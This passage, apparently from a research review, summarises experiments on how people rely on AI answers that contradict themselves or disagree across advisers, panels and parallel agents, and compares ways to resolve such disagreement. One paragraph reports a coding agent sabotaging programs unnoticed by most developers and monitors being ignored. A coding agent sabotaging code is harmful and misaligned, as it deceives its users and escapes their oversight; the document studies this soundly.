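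When the passages were consistent, 54 of these 57 people adopted the AI's answer. Disagreement among the passages made people less likely to adopt the AI's answer but hardly better at judging whether it was right, since they followed a correct majority almost exactly as often as a wrong one. Eleven people rejected a correct answer and five rejected a wrong one. So few people saw a wrong majority that the true rate of following one could be anywhere from about 44% to 86%, and the experiment could have missed a real difference.

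Participants' comments help explain why they did not choose better. Some picked the passage that seemed more logical or more fluent, and others picked the one that matched what they already believed. One was confident because "Germany came out twice out of the three passages", but the second passage with that answer only paraphrased the first, so it added no evidence.

Lee and colleagues recommend showing one answer when a model is right more than about 90% of the time, and two when it is less accurate. Two answers are easier to compare than three, and a conflict may stop people from accepting a weak model's first answer. But when two answers conflict, neither has a majority, so users have to choose for themselves, and most of these readers did not know the answer. The experiment measured switching only when there was a majority, so it does not show how often a conflicting pair led people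 to the right answer.

### Explanations that contradict their own answers

An assistant can also contradict itself within a single answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues first saw this in June 2024, when they watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions (*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, 2025). In one session, ChatGPT wrote that Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo, but also that each had hosted them twice.

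Participants could ask as many questions as they liked, so some found contradictions by asking again. One person had to work out whether Tesla's first car came out before Dropbox was founded. ChatGPT first dated the car to 2008 and later to 2006. The person noticed this, asked three more rounds of questions and reached the right answer. Another participant, who saw ChatGPT answer simple questions inconsistently, said, "I don't trust it as much."

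However, participants missed most of ChatGPT's errors. Its first answer was wrong in 13 of 48 tasks, and participants gave the same wrong answer in 9 of those 13. When they repeated the tasks with follow-up prompts, such as one telling ChatGPT to try again, they changed their final answer in only 3 of 47 cases. Some became more confident because ChatGPT had given the same answer several times, although a model can repeat an error just as consistently.

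Kim and colleagues then ran a larger experiment with 308 American adults. Each answered eight two-choice factual questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta. Each question was difficult enough that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered it correctly. The researchers had prepared Theta's responses in advance, and half of them were wrong. Some responses included an explanation, links to sources, or both.

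The researchers did not plan any contradictions, but three of the 12 explanations that ChatGPT wrote for wrong answers contained one. In one of these, ChatGPT wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction.

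People agreed with 83.3% of the wrong answers when the explanation was consistent, 69.7% when it was contradictory, and about 73% when there was no explanation. A contradictory explanation was therefore about as persuasive as none, but people still accepted most of the wrong answers.

This comparison is weaker than a true experiment because the researchers did not assign the contradictions at random. All of them came from three questions, where errors may have been easier to spot than in the others. The contradictory explanations also contained the information needed to find the right answer. Anyone who divided 213 by 430 could see that Brazil's share was less than two thirds. Two conflicting samples, such as two dates for the same treaty, often don't contain that information.

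Only wrong answers contained contradictions, so any loss of confidence in a contradictory answer helped participants, even if they rejected it without thinking. The results therefore don't show whether people would also have rejected a right answer with a contradictory explanation.

Links to sources had a more selective effect. When Theta gave no explanation, adding links raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 73.4% and lowered agreement with wrong ones from 78.2% to 68.2%. The links led to real, mostly accurate pages, so people could use them to check the answer, but 189 of the 308 participants never clicked one.

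### Contradictions in right and wrong answers alike

*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports an August 2025 experiment that reused Theta and the same type of question. This time the researchers put contradictions into some of the right answers and some of the wrong ones. For instance, one response correctly said that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, but added that the area had completely banned diving. Each of the 604 participants saw eight responses, two for each combination of right or wrong and consistent or inconsistent.

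People agreed with Theta 85% of the time when its response was consistent and 62% when it was inconsistent. This drop of 23 percentage points is larger than the roughly 14-point drop in the earlier experiment. It is also better evidence that contradictions reduce reliance, because the researchers assigned the contradictions at random.

The combined figures don't show how much of the drop in agreement was due to people rejecting wrong answers. Half of Theta's answers were right, so if contradictions had reduced agreement with right and wrong answers equally, participants' accuracy would not have changed. Chen and colleagues report that consistency did affect accuracy, so the two drops were probably unequal, but these figures don't show which was larger. Their main statistical model did not test whether the drops differed.

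Rejecting Theta's answer also left people to rely on their own intuition, which was often poor on these questions. Participants agreed with 79.7% of its wrong answers and 70.7% of its right ones, probably because the wrong answers sounded more plausible. This difference was not quite statistically significant, but Kim and colleagues had found a similar pattern. On questions like these, someone who sees a contradiction in a right answer may replace that answer with a popular misconception.

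Some participants first watched a short video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The videos did not significantly change overall reliance. But people who watched the machine video, which explained how a model produces text, were more sensitive to contradictions. They agreed with 87% of consistent responses and 57% of inconsistent ones. Users may take a contradiction more seriously if they know how the system works, although this experiment did not establish that this knowledge helped them pick the right answer.

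### Two assessments of the same car

A system can give users a single verdict and still show them that its separate assessments disagreed. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested this with 240 people in Germany and Austria who had experience of buying or evaluating used cars. Each person judged whether the asking prices in 16 online listings were reasonable or too high. Three car experts had already determined the right answer for each listing.

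The AI advice came from separate calls to one model, GPT-5.1. One call assessed the price using photographs of the car, and another used specifications such as its age and mileage. A third call had all this information and gave the overall verdict. Half the participants saw only this verdict, while the others also saw the two assessments. Each call had different evidence, so the calls resemble parallel instances with different documents more than repeated samples of one prompt.

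The researchers chose listings so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time, whether or not the two assessments agreed. Agreement was therefore no evidence that the verdict was right, but participants did not know this. The table shows the share of verdicts that participants followed.

| Photo and specification assessments | Overall verdict | Followed when assessments were hidden | Followed when assessments were shown |
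|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | Right | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Agreed | Wrong | 62.5% | 75.0% |
| Disagreed | Right | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Disagreed | Wrong | 53.8% | 53.3% |

People followed the verdict more often when they were shown that the assessments agreed, whether the verdict was right or wrong, but showing them that the assessments disagreed had almost no effect. Mishra and colleagues had predicted the reverse, expecting a visible conflict to help people catch errors.

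Even when the assessments were hidden, people rejected wrong verdicts more often on listings where the assessments disagreed. The cars that drew conflicting assessments from the model may also have looked more doubtful to people. The evidence for this is weak, because only eight listings in each category had a wrong verdict.

Half of the participants also received explanations. These raised the share of correct verdicts that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, but did not help them reject wrong ones. Where the assessments disagreed, each explanation supported only its own assessment and did not address the conflict. For example, a photo-based explanation might mention the good paintwork and another the high mileage, with no discussion of which mattered more to the price.

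### When showing agreement improves decisions

On listings where the assessments agreed, showing them raised the share of right decisions by 3.8 percentage points, even though people caught fewer of the AI's errors. The gain came from people following the AI more often when it was right. If a is the share of verdicts that are right, the change in accuracy, in percentage points, is

9.2 × a − 12.5 × (1 − a)

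The first term is the gain from following more right verdicts (80.0 − 70.8 = 9.2), and the second is the loss from rejecting fewer wrong ones (37.5 − 25.0 = 12.5). With the AI right 75% of the time, the change is 6.9 − 3.1 = 3.8 points, as the experiment found. Gain and loss are equal when a is 12.5 / 21.7, or 57.6%, so showing agreement improves accuracy only if the AI is right more often than that. Showing agreement would lower accuracy by 1.7 points if the AI were right 50% of the time, and raise it by 7.0 points if the AI were right 90% of the time.

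The threshold is approximate. The loss is estimated from only 240 decisions about wrong verdicts in each group, and Mishra and colleagues could not establish that agreement affected reliance on right and wrong verdicts differently. If the two effects were equal, the threshold would be 50%. The calculation also assumes that people would react the same way to an AI with a different accuracy, which is plausible for a first encounter but less so once users have seen how often the AI is wrong.

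The threshold should be higher when following wrong advice does more harm than rejecting right advice. If it does three times as much harm, the loss term becomes 37.5 and the threshold rises to 37.5 / 46.7, or about 80%. The used-car AI, at 75%, would then fall below the threshold, so showing users that its assessments agreed would do more harm than good.

In practice, the relevant figure is the AI's accuracy when its answers agree, which can differ from its overall accuracy. In the tests on graduate science questions, GPT-4.1's high-agreement answers were right only about half the time. The 58% threshold does not apply exactly to those questions because they had four options, so someone who rejects one wrong answer may choose another wrong one.

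Participants in the car experiment would have done better if they had relied on the AI more. Those who saw only the overall verdict made the correct decision 61.8% of the time, and those who also saw the separate assessments and explanations did so 66.9% of the time. If they had followed every verdict, they would have been correct 75% of the time. Across the experiment, people overrode correct advice about twice as often as wrong advice. Almost anything that made the AI more persuasive would therefore have raised their accuracy, whether or not it helped them judge the advice.

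### Why the results differ

In three of the experiments, people relied less on an AI that contradicted itself, but in the used-car experiment a visible disagreement had no effect. The results differ partly because the researchers compared different things. The table shows how often people followed the AI when they saw a plain answer, consistent material or contradictory material.

| Experiment | Plain answer | Consistent | Contradictory |
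|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, people who first disagreed with the AI | 93% | 95% | 70% |
| Kim and colleagues, wrong answers only | 73% | 83% | 70% |
| Chen and colleagues, all answers | Not tested | 85% | 62% |
| Mishra and colleagues, right verdicts | 69–71% | 80% | 69% |
| Mishra and colleagues, wrong verdicts | 54–63% | 75% | 53% |

A plain answer is a single passage in Lee et al., an answer without an explanation in Kim et al., and an overall verdict without the separate assessments in Mishra et al.

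In every row, people followed the AI less often when the material was contradictory than when it was consistent. In the used-car experiment, people followed 75% of wrong verdicts when they saw the assessments agree and 53% when they saw them disagree. This gap arose because agreement made people more trusting than the plain verdict did, not because disagreement made them more cautious. The experiment by Chen and colleagues had no plain answers for comparison, so part of its 23-point gap could also come from consistent explanations making Theta more persuasive.

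In the Nobel experiment, by contrast, people already followed a single passage nearly every time. Consistent passages could hardly increase their reliance, so the drop to 70% must reflect the conflict itself. Those readers had no overall verdict and had to choose between the passages, while the car buyers could accept a verdict that the system had reached with all the evidence.

This suggests that people react more to a disagreement that the system leaves unresolved than to one it has apparently settled. If an assistant gives a firm verdict and mentions a disagreement underneath, users may ignore the warning. However, the experiments also differed in their tasks, participants and models, and none compared the two presentations directly. A better test would show all participants the same conflicting answers and give only half of the participants an overall verdict.

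Mishra and colleagues suggest another explanation, that participants did not know what the disagreement meant. The interface did not present it as a warning, and the researchers did not record whether people looked at the separate assessments. Ignoring the disagreement was also the right response in this experiment, because the verdict was equally reliable whether or not the assessments disagreed. One design they propose would show the assessments only when they conflict, which would avoid the unjustified boost from agreement. But displaying a conflict made no difference in their data, so users would probably need to be told how much it matters.

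Contradictions can improve decisions even if people cannot tell which answer is right, provided they occur mostly when the AI is wrong. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a contradiction makes people d percentage points less likely to follow the AI, whether it is right or wrong. If a share a of the AI's contradictory answers are right, the accuracy of people's decisions on those questions changes by

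d × (1 − 2a)

If d is 25 points, people become 10 points more accurate when 30% of the contradictory answers are right, and 10 points less accurate when 70% are. The contradictions that Kim and colleagues studied occurred only in wrong answers, so a was zero and doubting those answers could only improve accuracy. The Nobel experiment was designed so that the majority answer was right in half of the splits. Developers therefore need to know whether their model's contradictory answers to two-option questions are right more than half the time before they can predict whether showing the contradictions will help.

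### Stakes, long use and contradictions days apart

Participants in these four experiments had little to lose. They judged Nobel prizes, unusual facts and cars they were not going to buy, usually for a fixed fee. Chen and colleagues describe their setting as low-stakes and short-term. Someone deciding whether to have an operation may check a contradiction more carefully than a paid participant, or may find it more distressing. The experiments did not measure distress, so they cannot show whether conflicting medical answers would affect users the way conflicting prognoses affected some relatives of intensive-care patients.

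All the questions also had an agreed right answer. Questions about a career or a family dispute have no such answer against which to measure overreliance, and conflicting advice may show users considerations they had missed.

The controlled experiments were short, typically 7 to 20 minutes. In the car experiment, participants received no feedback, so they could not learn whether agreement was a reliable sign. Regular users may learn that an assistant's contradictions usually signal a problem, or may see so many harmless ones that they stop paying attention. A small drop in perceived capacity could also grow with each contradiction, or disappear after a few good answers.

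The researchers measured some beliefs about competence more carefully than beliefs about honesty. In the Nobel experiment, people rated only the AI's capacity. A user might see a contradiction as an ordinary mistake or as a sign that the system says whatever is convenient, and these interpretations could affect later reliance differently.

The controlled experiments also presented each contradiction within one response or on one screen, where people could compare the conflicting statements. A user who asks the same question on Monday and again on Thursday may not remember the first answer well enough to notice a conflict. Even if they do, they may already have acted on the first answer, and may assume that the second is better because it is newer. The ChatGPT sessions came closer to this situation because the answers changed as people asked more questions, but each session lasted only about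 an hour. To study longer gaps, researchers could give people an answer to act on, invite them back several days later, and randomly assign some of them to receive the opposite answer.

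## Experiments with several AI advisers

A system can also show disagreement by presenting separate advisers, for example by displaying answers from several instances side by side. Researchers can vary how many advisers agree and whether people see the extra opinions automatically or only on request. In these experiments, disagreement usually made people follow the AI less often, but it did much less to help them tell right advice from wrong.

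### A second opinion on every decision

In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) asked American crowd workers to decide whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. An AI model gave an answer for each review and was right on 15. In the first experiment, with 428 people, some participants saw only the AI's answer. The others also saw a second opinion on every review, from workers who had judged the reviews earlier without AI.

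The researchers chose three groups of these earlier workers, who had agreed with the AI on about 77%, 50% and 30% of the reviews. Second opinions from each group reduced overreliance and increased underreliance. When the opinions came from the group that agreed most often, the share of wrong AI answers that participants followed fell by 12 percentage points, and the share of right answers they rejected rose by 6.1 points. Accuracy did not change significantly.

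These two figures give a rough idea of when second opinions would help. If a is the share of the AI's answers that are right, accuracy changes, in percentage points, by

12 × (1 − a) − 6.1 × a

When the AI is right 75% of the time, the second opinions change accuracy by 3.0 − 4.6 = −1.6 points, too little for the experiment to distinguish from zero. The gain and loss are equal when a is about 66%, so these second opinions would improve accuracy only if the AI were right less often than that. If following a wrong answer did three times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the threshold would rise to about 85%, and the second opinions would be worth showing even with this AI.

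Many of the second opinions were poor. The table, calculated from the published agreement rates, shows how often each group was right and how much its agreement revealed about the AI.

| Earlier workers | Second opinion right | AI right when they agreed | AI right when they disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI most often | 72% | 80% | 57% |
| Agreed about half the time | 52% | 77% | 73% |
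| Agreed least often | 42% | 78% | 74% |

Only the first group's disagreement was a useful warning that the AI might be wrong, and even then the AI was right more often than the worker. Disagreement from the other two groups was almost uninformative, because the AI was still right 75% of the time. Yet participants followed the AI less when any of the groups disagreed with it, whether or not the AI was right.

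Lu and colleagues found that participants did not follow the AI more when a second opinion agreed with it, although participants in the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues did. Lu and colleagues suggest that their participants may have used the general level of agreement to estimate how good the AI was, without working out who was right about each review.

Most participants can't have read the reviews carefully. The median time for the whole experiment was 176 seconds, and the reviews contained about 5,800 words, so reading them all in that time would have required a speed of roughly 2,000 words a minute. The results therefore apply mainly to people who skim the material and rely on advice. Many users of AI assistants may do the same, but someone who reads both sides of a disagreement may handle it better.

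### Human or AI, imposed or requested

In a second experiment, with 516 people, Lu and colleagues reused the earlier workers' judgements but told some participants that the judgements came from another AI model. The stated source made no significant difference overall. Underreliance rose in all four groups that saw second opinions, and accuracy fell significantly in two of them. But a real second AI might share more of the first AI's mistakes than the workers did. Participants also never saw the same system give two opposing answers, which they might have taken as a sign that it was unreliable.

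In the third experiment, with 336 people, participants saw a second opinion only if they pressed a button. Most people with the button never pressed it. In the group whose second opinions usually agreed with the AI, 31 people (34%) pressed it at least once, compared with 44 (39%) in the group whose second opinions usually disagreed. Among everyone who had the button, underreliance still rose, but overreliance did not fall significantly.

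The results looked better for some of the people who requested opinions. Lu and colleagues matched each of them with a similar participant who had no button, based on characteristics such as age and education. When the opinions usually agreed with the AI, people who requested them followed 47% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 61% for their matches, and their underreliance did not rise significantly. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for their matches, a difference that could be due to chance. When the opinions usually disagreed with the AI, underreliance rose again among people who requested them.

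This is only tentative evidence that requested opinions work better than imposed ones. The matched comparison was exploratory and included 31 pairs. People who request an opinion may also be more sceptical of AI to begin with, and matching them on age and education would not remove that difference. The main analysis also treated each person's 20 decisions as independent, which makes small differences look more certain than they are.

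People had at best a slight sense of when they needed help. In one group, those who used the button requested opinions on 51% of the AI's wrong answers and 47% of its right ones. In the other group, the figures were 43% and 37%. People who never press the button also get no warning, so a system whose sampled answers disagree about a dangerous drug dose should warn the user without being asked.

### Panels of one, three and five

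Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested whether more advisers help. Their two studies had 348 participants, who did the tasks in Japanese. In the first study, 260 people each made 50 predictions about one of three questions: whether an American in the 1990s earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet their partner again. As in other judge-adviser experiments, people answered before and after seeing the advice.

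The advisers were decision trees rather than language models. A decision tree is a simple program that sorts cases by a series of tests, such as whether a person is married or works more than 40 hours a week. Each tree was right on 35 of the 50 cases, or 70%. GPT-4o wrote a short explanation of each prediction, based on the three facts that had most influenced the tree. All the trees on a task learned from the same 500 examples, so their errors probably overlapped.

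On two of the three tasks, people with three advisers were more accurate than people with one. Average accuracy on the income task was 73.7% with three advisers and 70.6% with one. On the dating task, the medians were 68% and 64%. The difference on the reoffending task was not significant, and five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task. But each group had only 26 to 32 people, so the study is weak evidence that three is the best number.

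The level of agreement among the advisers had a clearer effect on what people did. The table covers cases in which a person's first answer differed from the majority answer of a three-adviser panel. Each question had two possible answers, so either the person or the majority was right.

| Task | Switched to a correct majority, 3–0 | Switched to a correct majority, 2–1 | Kept a correct answer, 3–0 | Kept a correct answer, 2–1 |
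|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

On every task, a unanimous panel was more persuasive than a split one, whether its advice was right or wrong. On the income task, people gave up about four in five of their correct answers when all three advisers opposed them, compared with two in five when one adviser agreed with them. But with one adviser on their side, they also ignored the majority more often when it was right. One participant said, "Sometimes the three AIs disagreed, and it confused me."

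With five advisers, a single dissenter reduced the rate at which people switched to the majority's answer from 67% to 38% on the reoffending task and from 65% to 42% on the dating task. The fall from 88% to 74% on the income task was not significant. People's final answers were more accurate than their first ones on all three tasks when the panel split 4–1, but on none when it split 3–2. Their confidence fell after a 3–2 split on the income and reoffending tasks.

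Tsuchiya and Baba attribute the lack of improvement to hesitation and confusion. Another possible reason is that a 3–2 majority is weak evidence. Even if the trees' errors were independent, it would be no more reliable than a single tree. People who hesitated over a 3–2 split may therefore have responded sensibly.

### When a dissenting adviser would help

The income figures can be used to estimate when the more cautious response is better. Suppose q is the share of these first disagreements in which the panel's majority is right. People end up with the right answer either by switching to a correct majority or by keeping their own correct answer. If they respond as they did to unanimous panels, their accuracy is

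0.90 × q + 0.21 × (1 − q)

If they respond as they did to split panels, it is

0.46 × q + 0.60 × (1 − q)

Compared with the trusting response, the cautious response gives an average of 0.44 fewer correct answers per case when the majority is right and 0.39 more when it is wrong. If q is the share of disagreements in which the majority is right, the two responses are equally accurate when 0.44 × q = 0.39 × (1 − q), so q is 0.39 / 0.83, or 47%. Both then lead to the right answer about 53% of the time. If the majority is right in 70% of the disagreements, the trusting response is more accurate (69% against 50%). If the majority is right in only 30%, the cautious response is more accurate (56% against 42%). The same calculation gives thresholds of 59% for the reoffending task and 60% for the dating task.

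Whether a user should trust the panel over their own judgement depends on how often the panel is right when the two disagree, which in turn depends on how much the user knows. Suppose a panel is right 70% of the time, a user is right 64% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. Only the panel is right in 25.2% of cases (0.70 × 0.36), and only the user is right in 19.2% (0.30 × 0.64). The panel is therefore right in 57% of their disagreements, so the trusting response is better on the income task. For an expert who is right 80% of the time, the figure falls to 37%, and the cautious response is better. The same display of disagreement could therefore help a specialist and mislead a beginner.

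These thresholds are illustrative because Tsuchiya and Baba did not assign the splits at random. The cases on which the trees disagreed may have differed in other ways from the cases on which they agreed. On the income task, for example, people were less confident in their first answers, which they gave before seeing any advice, on cases where the panel split. The calculation therefore does not show that adding a dissenter to a unanimous panel would change people's responses by the amounts in the table. To measure that, researchers could show everyone the same case and the same majority, and randomly decide who also sees a dissenting answer.

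Even the observed difference in accuracy is uncertain. When people on the income task initially disagreed with the panel, their final answers were right 57% of the time if the panel was unanimous and 51% if it was split. Tsuchiya and Baba mark this difference as significant in their table but report in their text that it was not.

In the second study, 88 more people saw three advisers with human faces, names and a conversational style. One participant found an adviser called William "a bit pushy", but these human features had no significant effect on accuracy or reliance.

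### Several voices from one model

Copies of one language model can also act as a panel. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026) describes an experiment in which 127 people joined group chats with three agents that all ran on GPT-4o. Each person discussed one factual claim and one question of values over four rounds, and rated their opinion and confidence before and after each round.

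In one group, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In another, one agent opposed the participant and two supported them. A third group began with the same split, but one supporter changed sides in the third round and the other in the fourth.

On factual claims, people changed their opinions fastest and furthest when all the agents opposed them, and least when two agents supported them. On questions of values, the differences were smaller and less consistent. Because the two supporting agents made up most of the panel, the experiment does not isolate the effect of one dissenter in an otherwise opposing panel. Tsuchiya and Baba's figures begin to isolate that effect.

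Participants whose supporting agents changed sides became more confident late in the chat, and ended up more confident than those whose supporting agents did not. Lee and Lee suggest that gradual agreement can feel like accumulating evidence even when the information is the same. It had the opposite effect on some participants, who suspected that someone had staged the discussion when an agent switched sides without explanation. Others dismissed the supportive agents as "yes-men" and gave more weight to the one that disagreed with them.

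Users who see instances of an AI system discuss a question until they agree may become more confident without learning anything new. Lee and Lee propose telling users whether the agents share sources and giving a short reason when an agent changes its answer. In their experiment, they measured how far people's opinions moved, but not whether the new opinions were more accurate.

A model can also present its two most likely answers without attributing them to separate advisers. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this on 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. People adopted an AI suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% when it was wrong. Seeing both candidates helped them recognise right answers but gave no significant benefit when the model was wrong. Seeing two options may have led people to look for the better one even when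 both were wrong.

### Quiz teams with two AI partners

People can learn more about AI advisers if they work with the same ones repeatedly. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players in nine teams. Before each round, a team chose two AI partners from a pool of 16 systems, built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the questions they answered together, the players gave a first answer, saw each AI's answer, explanation and stated confidence, and then decided on a final answer. The researchers recorded 1,440 of these decisions over 24 matches.

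In one question, the players had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. They correctly said nitrogen. One AI made an arithmetic mistake and answered carbon with 93% confidence, while the other answered nitrogen with 87% confidence. The players kept their answer.

The players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and those of a randomly chosen AI partner 59.4%. The final answers were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 77.6% for always picking the better of the two AI answers. These teams therefore gained a lot from conflicting advice, unlike the film reviewers. But they were enthusiasts who discussed the answers with one another, and the questions were written so that humans and AI systems would have different strengths.

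Teams treated agreement between the AIs as a sign of reliability. When both AIs gave the same right answer, teams switched to it 82% of the time, but they switched only 45% of the time when the AIs disagreed, even if one was right. Teams gave up a correct first answer for a wrong AI answer in only 1.7% of cases overall, but in more than 10% of cases when both AIs gave the same wrong answer.

The teams had the most trouble when one AI repeated their own mistake, failing to adopt a correct AI answer 64.5% of the time. An assistant that shows two conflicting answers could cause the same problem. A user with a misconception may take the matching answer as confirmation, but might have accepted the right answer if the assistant had shown only that one.

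When the humans and AIs on a team disagreed, choosing by the AIs' stated confidence was little better than chance. Explanations that cited clues in the question were more useful, and made teams 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer. In one case, one AI agreed with the players with 95% confidence, and the other gave a different answer with 80% confidence. The players chose the second AI's answer, which was correct, because its explanation cited the text of the question.

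Teams also got better at picking the right AI when two disagreed, with their success rate rising from 27.1% to 75.0% over the tournament. The study was observational, so changes in the topics or in the choice of partners may explain some of this increase. But players saw how each system performed, so they plausibly learned which one to trust. Users can't learn this about repeated samples from one model, because no track record distinguishes the second sample from the first.

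### Supervising parallel agents

Someone who runs several agents at once has to monitor their work as well as judge their answers. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers and researchers who regularly ran several AI coding sessions in parallel, most often three. Participants sometimes missed an agent's question or error while watching another session, and some forgot what they had asked an agent to do. One participant found that when agents did overlapping work, reconciling the differences took longer than doing the tasks in sequence.

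The researchers then built a planning tool and dashboard and tested them with 16 developers. Each developer worked on one project with the tool and another without it. With the tool, they completed 63% more tasks per minute and ran an average of 3.25 agents at their busiest, compared with 2.31 without it.

The 16 developers' sense of control and their trust in the output did not improve significantly with the tool. Nine saw no difference in how easy the output was to verify, four preferred the tool, and three preferred working without it. One said that with the tool they were "less likely to ask follow-up questions in the terminal and deeply inspect." The sessions were short and did not require a systematic code review, so the study did not measure how many errors the developers missed.

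Other research suggests that they might have missed many. Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to notice that a coding agent had sabotaged their program. Even when a monitor displayed an explicit warning, 56% accepted the malicious code. Based on interviews with 12 people, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports that users often don't realise when they have stopped checking an agent's work properly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who have to repeatedly approve an agent's actions stop paying attention to them.

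Busy users could dismiss a warning that two agents disagree, as they do other messages. Long and colleagues did not test this, because their agents worked on different tasks. Their dashboard alerts users when an agent finishes, reports an error, asks a question or gets stuck. It could mark two tasks as completed without alerting the user that the agents had reached opposite conclusions.

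## Ways for a model to resolve or report its own disagreement

A system can resolve or report a disagreement between its answers in several ways, which differ in cost, accuracy, and how much work they leave to the reader.

### One question, ten answers

In this invented case, a woman is leaving her job to join a competitor. Her employer gave her share options, which let her buy its shares at a fixed price. She gives an assistant the 40-page rules of the share plan and asks how long she has to use the options. The software samples ten answers. Six give 90 days, the plan's general deadline. Three give 12 months, which applies only to people who retire. One gives 30 days and quotes a clause about people who join a competitor. The 30-day answer is right, and she will lose the options if she waits longer.

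The table shows what she might read under each method and how many times the software would run the model, assuming a debate with three rounds of discussion.

| Method | What she might read | Model runs |
|---|---|---|
| Silent vote | "You have 90 days." | 10 |
| Check against the source | "You have 30 days. Clause 14 sets this deadline for people who join a competitor." | 11 or more |
| Synthesis by a coordinating model | "You have 30 days" if the coordinator weighs the quotation, "90 days" if it counts votes | 11 |
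| Debate between instances | "You have 90 days. All ten instances agreed after discussion." | 40 |
| Stated confidence | "You have 90 days. I am about 60% sure." | 1 |
| Summary of the rival answers | "Probably 90 days, the general deadline. It could be 30 days if you are joining a competitor, or 12 months if you are retiring." | 11 |
| Side-by-side display | All three answers, each with its reasons | 10 |

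A vote needs nothing beyond the ten samples, but it throws away the quotation along with the answer that contained it.

### Checking against a source

To check, the software searches a document or the web for evidence on each rival answer, then has the model answer again with that evidence in its context. A search for every deadline in the share plan would find all three clauses, and the woman's circumstances determine which one applies.

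Checking every answer would be slow. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that a model should use its own uncertainty to decide when to search, and cite research showing that current search agents use their tools too often. But a system that checks only when its sampled answers disagree won't check an answer when all the samples make the same error.

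Sethi gives a condition for when a correction is worth its cost. In the earlier example, every ten replacements produced a net gain of one right answer, so each replacement has to cost less than a tenth of what a right answer is worth. A check that saves someone's share options would easily meet this condition, but one that settles a pub quiz question might not.

Checks also make mistakes. Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek Flash write 100 claims about the lives of 20 people, then had Claude Sonnet 5 compare each claim with the person's Wikipedia article. Claude marked 20 claims as contradicted. The researchers inspected these by hand and found that 15 were either supported by the article or impossible to decide from it. A system that "corrected" all 20 would have changed 15 claims that the article did not contradict.

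The source can also be wrong. In the same study, the trivia answer key credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles. He won eight, as the model had answered. In the share-plan case, a more likely failure is that the search stops at the first deadline it finds. The woman would then read "90 days" with a real citation, which could persuade her more than a vote without one.

### Synthesis by a coordinating model

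A coordinating model reads all the answers, together with the reasoning and evidence behind them, and writes a new one. *Towards Direct Latent-Space Synthesis for Parallel Branches in LLM-Agent Workflows* (2026) describes a case in which three agents looked for a character's reply in a video clip. One could not get the transcript, one found the reply through a web search, and one gave it from memory. The coordinator discounted the failed attempt and adopted the reply from the web search.

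Synthesis can be much more accurate than voting on long tasks. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares the two using eight runs of the model GLM-4.7-Flash per task. A single run scored 30.0 on average, a majority vote 32.8, and a coordinating agent built on the same model 47.9. At least one of the eight runs succeeded on 56.1% of tasks, so the coordinator found most of the available right answers. It sometimes built a right answer from runs that had all failed.

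It is harder for a coordinator to recover a right answer that most samples contradict, like the 30-day deadline, and a vote never does. In *PoTRE* (2026), a synthesis step recovered the right answer in 22% to 41% of such cases. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026), a system that examines the reasoning behind the rival answers recovered 65% of outvoted right answers on arithmetic word problems and 82% on competition mathematics. The tasks and models differed, so the comparison does not establish that auditing is the better method.

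Any method that can overrule a majority will sometimes overrule a correct one. The auditing system kept 97.3% of correct majorities on the word problems and 91.7% on the competition problems. On the word problems, it also recovered 65% of the right answers that had been outvoted, so it beats a vote if there are more than about four outvoted right answers for every 100 correct majorities. On the competition problems, the threshold is about ten. A model whose majorities are nearly always right might be better off with the vote.

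Some coordinators settle disagreements by majority vote. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) describes a system in which three AI specialists examined a medical image. The radiology agent correctly reported enlarged ventricles, while the cardiology and internal medicine agents called them normal. The coordinator noted the disagreement and acknowledged that imaging expertise was relevant, but sided with the other two because they were the majority. The system had recorded the correct finding and could have looked at the image again, but a patient would have seen only the wrong conclusion.

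### Debate between instances

In a debate, each instance answers alone, reads what the others wrote, and answers again. This is meant to let the instance with the best reasons persuade the rest. *Debate or Vote* (2025) attributes most of debate's improvement in accuracy to voting. With one small model, average accuracy rose from 72% for a single instance to 77% for a majority vote without discussion. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that debate was only slightly more accurate than voting on average, because the questions that only debate got right were largely offset by those that only voting got right.

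More recently, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) examined how discussion affects agreement between copies of a model in *Who Convinced Whom?*. They ran debates between three copies of the same model, using three small open models and 2,400 questions. For comparison, other copies reconsidered their answers for the same number of rounds without seeing the other copies' answers.

| Model | Accuracy after debate, compared with a vote | Unanimous wrong answers, compared with solitary reflection |
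|---|---|---|
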